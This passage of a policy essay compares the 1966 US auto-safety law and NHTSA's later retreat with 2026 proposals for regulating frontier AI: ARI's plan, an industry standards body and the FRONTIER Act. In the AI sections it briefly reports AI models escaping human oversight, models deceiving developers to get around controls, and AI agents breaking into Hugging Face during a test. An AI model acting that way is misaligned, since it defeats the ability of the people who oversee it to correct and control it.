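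The rule then passed through four administrations. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) outlines the sequence:

- **1974:** Manufacturers had met an interim requirement with interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Congress banned rules requiring them and gave itself a veto over future passive restraint rules. The Ford administration later withdrew the airbag rule.
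- **1977 to 1979:** The Carter administration issued a new passive restraint rule for 1982. Congress let it stand, and a federal appeals court upheld it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*.
- **1981 to 1983:** The Reagan administration withdrew the rule because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that people could disconnect. The Supreme Court held in the State Farm case that the department had not properly explained its decision.
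- **1984:** The department required airbags or automatic belts in all cars after 1989, unless states with seat-belt laws came to cover two-thirds of the population.

By the early 1990s driver airbags had strong sales appeal, according to Albaum, and they displaced automatic belts because customers thought airbags were safer. The carmakers were also partly right to propose getting more people to wear belts as an alternative to airbags. The evidence before the court in 1972 included a projection that no device or law would raise belt use above 60 per cent, but it reached 86 per cent in 2012. The 1984 rule may have helped raise belt use, since it gave opponents of airbags a reason to support state belt laws.

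### From standards to recalls

In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst see the airbag case as part of a larger retreat from setting standards. Until 1974, they write, NHTSA mainly wrote standards, some of which forced carmakers to develop technology they did not want. By the mid-1980s it had mostly turned to recalls. Courts had been hard on its rules but readily supported action over specific faults in particular cars. Congress gave similar signals, which Reagan's deregulation programme reinforced.

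Mashaw and Harfst call the years from about 1986 to 2002 the "Ice Age of Rulemaking". When new standards came, largely because Congress ordered them, most required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit. One example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. NHTSA also relied more on star ratings for new cars, voluntary agreements and non-binding guidance. By the time Mashaw and Harfst wrote, the agency was in some years recalling more vehicles than Americans bought new.

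This approach avoided lawsuits, but the two scholars find no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall safety, and think that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to more deaths. They cite a critic of their history, Cary Coglianese, a law professor who told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that neither the slowdown in rules nor the surge in recalls stood up to empirical scrutiny. They reply to quantitative critics that the data are hard to compare and that nobody has defined how much rulemaking to expect. Counting rules would in any case not test their more important claim, which is about how much the rules demand.

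The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends the system, arguing that detailed standards suit mature technology, while the power to order recalls covers technology too new for a standard. NHTSA first asked what safety rules electric vehicles might need in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010. Manufacturers did not have to wait for approval during those years because they certify their own cars, and the agency could still act against dangerous ones. But old standards can hold back new products. Cameras and screens that replace side mirrors had been on sale in Europe since 2016 but were still unavailable in the United States, where the rules were written for mirrors.

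This is a good argument for having defect authority alongside standards, but a less convincing answer to Mashaw and Harfst, because a recall corrects a fault in a particular product and does little to make a whole industry adopt something better. Recalls probably could not have put airbags in every car, for example. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, makes a related complaint about automated driving, for which NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes but set no safety requirements.

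In 2026 NHTSA was removing rules. Covington (2026), a law firm that advises companies on vehicle regulation, reports that in January the agency asked the public to identify "vestigial" standards, those that may no longer serve a safety purpose but still impose costs or constrain innovation. It received nearly 40 comments. On 3 June it issued 14 final rules deleting obsolete text, including parts of the standards on roof strength and steering columns. An executive order of January 2025 requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation.

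Much of this is routine cleanup, since newer requirements had already replaced the deleted text. NHTSA made a more substantial change in April, when it postponed a rule on seat-belt warnings until September 2028 because manufacturers said they needed more time. The new date is two years later than planned for front seats and one year later for rear seats. Belts account for more than half the lives saved in Kahane's total, so delaying a rule meant to get more people to wear them could matter more than all 14 deletions.

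### What would have happened without the law

Much of the disagreement about lives saved is about what carmakers would have done without the Act. Simons and colleagues may give the rules too much credit, because they assume that the share of cars voluntarily fitted with a device would have stayed where it was just before the rule was proposed. A device in 30 per cent of cars might have reached 80 per cent through competition alone. Their method can also give the rules too little credit, because it treats safety equipment on 1967 models as voluntary. The government's purchasing requirements already covered that model year, and Congress was debating mandatory standards while carmakers prepared those cars.

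The airbag gives some support to each side. Ford and General Motors helped develop it, then opposed the rules that would have required it. Airbags later spread through Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers wanted them, but Albaum attributes that demand to good experience in the United States, where regulation had helped bring them into use. The case for the law is therefore stronger for airbags than for stability control, which manufacturers were already installing in large numbers. Kahane adds that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

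The cause of the retreat is also disputed. The 1966 Act made ambitious rules vulnerable by requiring them to be stated in objective terms and letting companies sue before they took effect. But Miller's dissent shows that judges could have read the same words more generously. Mashaw and Harfst blame a legal culture shared by all three branches of government, and call the later freeze "massively over-determined". White House reviewers delayed rules, some of the agency's own leaders had little enthusiasm for its mission, and John Dingell, who controlled the House committee responsible for NHTSA, blocked attempts to revive it.

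Politics probably delayed the airbag more than the courts did. The 1972 ruling allowed the agency to require airbags once it had specified a better test dummy, and by 1979 a court had upheld a new version of the rule. The Reagan administration withdrew that version two years later, and the Supreme Court made the government reconsider.

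## Proposals for AI standards bodies compared with the 1966 model

By 2026 Americans were having a similar argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Advocacy groups wanted the government to set binding safety standards, while three leading developers planned a standards body of their own. Both sides based their proposals mainly on financial regulation. Two writers compare AI with cars instead. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, wants an AI counterpart to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, while Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, warns against copying auto regulation.

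### Standards set by government

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" written by the government rather than AI companies. The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971. They cited incidents that summer of AI models escaping human oversight, and also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. The letter does not mention cars, but its complaint that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" is close to Nader's view of the engineers' society SAE.

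A longer plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. The frameworks would cover five areas:

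- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- large-scale manipulation
- the automation of AI research
- loss of human control

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Government examiners would check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge the quality of the frameworks itself. ARI bases its proposal on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, the board that oversees company auditors, and the quarterly reports that listed companies file.

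ARI's standards could rise but never fall below the level of protection already reached. The 1966 Act had no such rule, so the Reagan administration could try to withdraw the passive restraint standard.

### Standards set by an industry body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded AI standards body. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its members under federal supervision. The usual example is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Most firms that sell securities to the public must by law belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules.

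OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to Li Jia's (2026) summary of the report for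 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

The new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Li adds that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

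Without federal supervision, the Authority would lack FINRA's legal backing. A company that disliked a rule could presumably leave. In that respect the Authority would be closer to SAE, or to the board of company presidents that John Bugas of Ford proposed to the Senate in 1966. It could still do useful groundwork, as SAE did with the steering-column test that the government later made binding.

In April 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that several government-licensed private bodies compete to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Competition might produce better rules than a single body would, but it could also reward the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would also end the legal protection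 of every company it had certified.

### Two lessons drawn from cars

Frazier's model for an AI institute is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by car insurers. It crashes cars and publishes ratings, but cannot order a manufacturer to do anything. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Just three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers then redesigned their cars to do better, although no federal standard required it. A similar AI institute could publish comparisons without waiting for Congress.

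Two of the Institute's advantages would be harder to reproduce for AI. Insurers pay for car crashes, so they have a financial reason to fund honest research, but the cost of an AI disaster might fall on people with no connection to any insurer of the developer. The Institute can also buy its test cars from a dealer, whereas an AI research institute could not buy a model that a company uses only internally. ARI argues that such models can reach dangerous capability levels before the public sees them. To test them, an institute would need either the companies' cooperation or a law giving it access.

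Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has long argued that developers should be free to release new technology by default and that government should deal with harms as they appear. Car regulation gives this view some support, since rules written for mirrors kept camera systems off American cars years after Europeans could buy them. But the 1966 Act did not require carmakers to get prior approval. Some of the 2026 AI proposals would involve the government earlier and more closely, so Thierer's objection to prior approval applies more strongly to them than to the 1966 model.

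### Where the plans stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December, and the companies do not appear to have launched their standards body. The administration was relying on executive action. In June, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

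The most detailed bill was the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for company frameworks and license private, independent verification organisations. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations for continuous assessment.

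Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was a long way off and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

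The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Senate Democrats were already debating how to act quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, called on the next majority leader to have a "day-one plan" that included support for third-party evaluation. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for that post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, whereas in 1966 Congress had a president who wanted a law.

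### The designs side by side

| | 1966 vehicle Act | ARI blueprint | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Secretary of Commerce | Federal regulator, with advice from industry and researchers | A body founded by the developers |
| Who tests | Manufacturer certifies; government can check | Government; accredited private verifiers may join later | Outside testers and certified auditors; the body's own role undecided |
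| What happens after a defect | Manufacturer must notify owners; free repair required from 1974 | Government can halt or recall a model, subject to court review | Companies report incidents; enforcement powers not settled |
| Preemption | States cannot set different standards on the same aspect of performance | States can set stricter rules | None, since a private body cannot displace state law |
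| Liability | Meeting the standard does not prevent lawsuits | Same as in 1966 | Unchanged unless legislators act |

ARI's plan most resembles the 1966 Act on who writes the rules and on liability. It differs most on testing, where it does not rely on the company's word. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the 1966 Act on preemption. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and its sponsors had laws in California, New York and Illinois in mind. Carmakers accepted national standards in 1966 partly to avoid 50 sets of state rules, and AI developers have the same interest. ARI worries that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one.

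### Whether AI safety can be stated in objective terms

A laboratory can measure the force on a steering column in pounds. The closest AI equivalent is an evaluation, a set of tasks designed to show whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. ARI wants companies to express their thresholds as "model behavior or evaluation results", which is similar to a performance standard. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

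An AI standard that set numerical requirements could still produce inconsistent test results, the problem that defeated the airbag rule in the Chrysler case. A model's score depends on the instructions, software tools and time that testers give it, so two competent laboratories can get different results. A regulator could specify every detail of the test, but developers might then train their models to pass it without making them safer in other situations.

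The FRONTIER Act does not set such precise standards. Verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No instrument measures that, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Congress can leave out the 1966 phrase "objective terms", but companies would then be less certain about what they must do. ARI complains that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI, which advocates strict regulation, thus has the same reason to want published standards as a carmaker had in 1966.

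Automated driving is the nearest real test of the 1966 model for AI, because NHTSA has to regulate driving software under the 1966 wording. The SELF DRIVE bill of 2026 would require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For example, a developer might use simulations, track tests and records from public roads to support a claim that its cars reliably avoid pedestrians at night. An official can check objectively that the safety case exists and covers the required subjects, but has to use judgement to decide whether the evidence is convincing.

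NHTSA's planned rule changes for driverless vehicles are more modest. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise standards on gear selectors, windshield wipers, defogging and lamps, which assume that a person is driving. The changes would remove obstacles to vehicles without manual controls, but would not set a minimum standard for how well the software drives. NHTSA has 60 years of experience and good crash data. If it has still found it easier to revise the wiper rules than to define competent driving, a new AI regulator should not expect to define safe general-purpose AI in a few months.

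Some AI rules can nevertheless be quite objective. A regulator can check whether a company ran the evaluations it promised, reported an incident on time or released a model that had crossed a stated threshold. ARI therefore treats compliance with a framework as a technical question that private verifiers can help answer, and the adequacy of the framework as a policy question for government. This division seems sensible, although adequacy is the harder question and matters most for safety.

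### Whether there are existing standards to adopt

Haddon could issue standards within five months because engineers and government buyers had already written most of them. An AI regulator would have less to work with. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards. It describes the international standards as systematic but often abstract, not designed for frontier AI and too slow to keep up with it. The company frameworks deal with frontier risks more directly, and the paper recommends combining the two.

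OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to draw on widely accepted standards and practices, and would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements. That is a little longer than Haddon had between the signing of the 1966 Act and his January deadline. But he inherited requirements with measurable limits, while many AI practices still describe what a careful company should do. Six months is probably enough time to require companies to have thresholds and test for them, but is unlikely to be enough to decide what every threshold should be.

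Starting from industry practice also invites the complaint Nader made in 1967, that the first standards merely gave the manufacturers what they wanted. ARI would first collect the companies' frameworks, then set a common minimum using their published commitments, government analysis and independent research. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require the others to adopt it in the next cycle. This resembles the 1966 plan to issue interim standards and then improve them. NHTSA's later retreat shows that a deadline for the first set of standards does not guarantee that the second set will be ambitious, which is a good reason for ARI's fixed review cycle.

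### Whether regulation must wait for a measured toll

Congress acted on cars after more than 49,000 people died on the roads in a single year. Frontier AI has no comparable death toll. Someone who shares Thierer's preference for dealing with harms as they appear would see this as a reason to wait, since early rules may target the wrong danger and burden useful products.

The signatories of the September letter reply that the risk is "catastrophic and plausibly existential". With harm of that kind, waiting for a death toll would mean acting only after the disaster. The FRONTIER Act sets a much lower threshold, defining a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Crashes on American roads killed 50 people about every nine hours in 1965. But those deaths occurred steadily and in separate crashes, so researchers could study thousands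 of them and improve the next year's cars, whereas a single AI incident might do all its damage before anyone had learned from it.

But regulation is harder to design and evaluate without a toll. Nobody can make Kahane's before-and-after comparisons for a disaster that has not happened, so a costly and useless AI rule might stay in force for years.

Reports of near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen model weights (the files that contain a trained model), loss of control, and cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls and so materially increased catastrophic risk. Such events can be informative even if nobody is hurt. According to Li, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a test in 2026. An incident like this gives a regulator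 something more specific to work with than a general fear of AI, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. It is a reasonable basis for mandatory reporting and testing, but a weaker one for detailed restrictions on how companies build models.

### Whether companies can certify themselves

Self-certification worked tolerably well for cars because one defective vehicle could injure only a few people, and the government could act after the first crashes to prevent more. A frontier model can serve millions of users at once, and an attacker with one copy can use it against many targets. If a company wrongly certifies such a model, the first failure might be catastrophic. This is the best argument for checking models before release, at least the few with the most dangerous capabilities.

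Models can also change after release. A car leaves the factory with a fixed steering column, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report before a developer deployed a "substantially modified" model, a term the Under Secretary would have to define. ARI would go further, with continuous examinations that also cover models in internal use. Self-certification could in principle handle such changes if companies had to certify every important update, but it would still depend on their judgement about which updates were important.

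The government has limited capacity to do the checking itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but Li reports that some members of the companies' working group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. Haddon was also short of staff, but he didn't have to inspect every new model of car because manufacturers certified their own. ARI expects the government will eventually have too many examinations to conduct alone.

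Private verifiers could supply the staff, though a verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. ARI's proposal would pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign one of two verifiers in each risk area. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer hire its own verifier from the licensed ones, and would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. ARI's safeguards look stronger because they reduce the conflict of interest instead of only monitoring it.

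A large carmaker could easily afford the capped fines of the 1966 Act. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. Fines that large would make a false declaration far more expensive, but they could not undo a catastrophe, and a developer might still misjudge its model in good faith.

Both plans therefore include emergency powers for dangers that the standards don't cover, much as the defect provisions of 1966 applied even to cars that met every standard. ARI's emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days, renewable, on a final finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would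 have to justify the order.

Such an order would work best against a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer cannot recall every copy, so an effective check on those models has to come before release.
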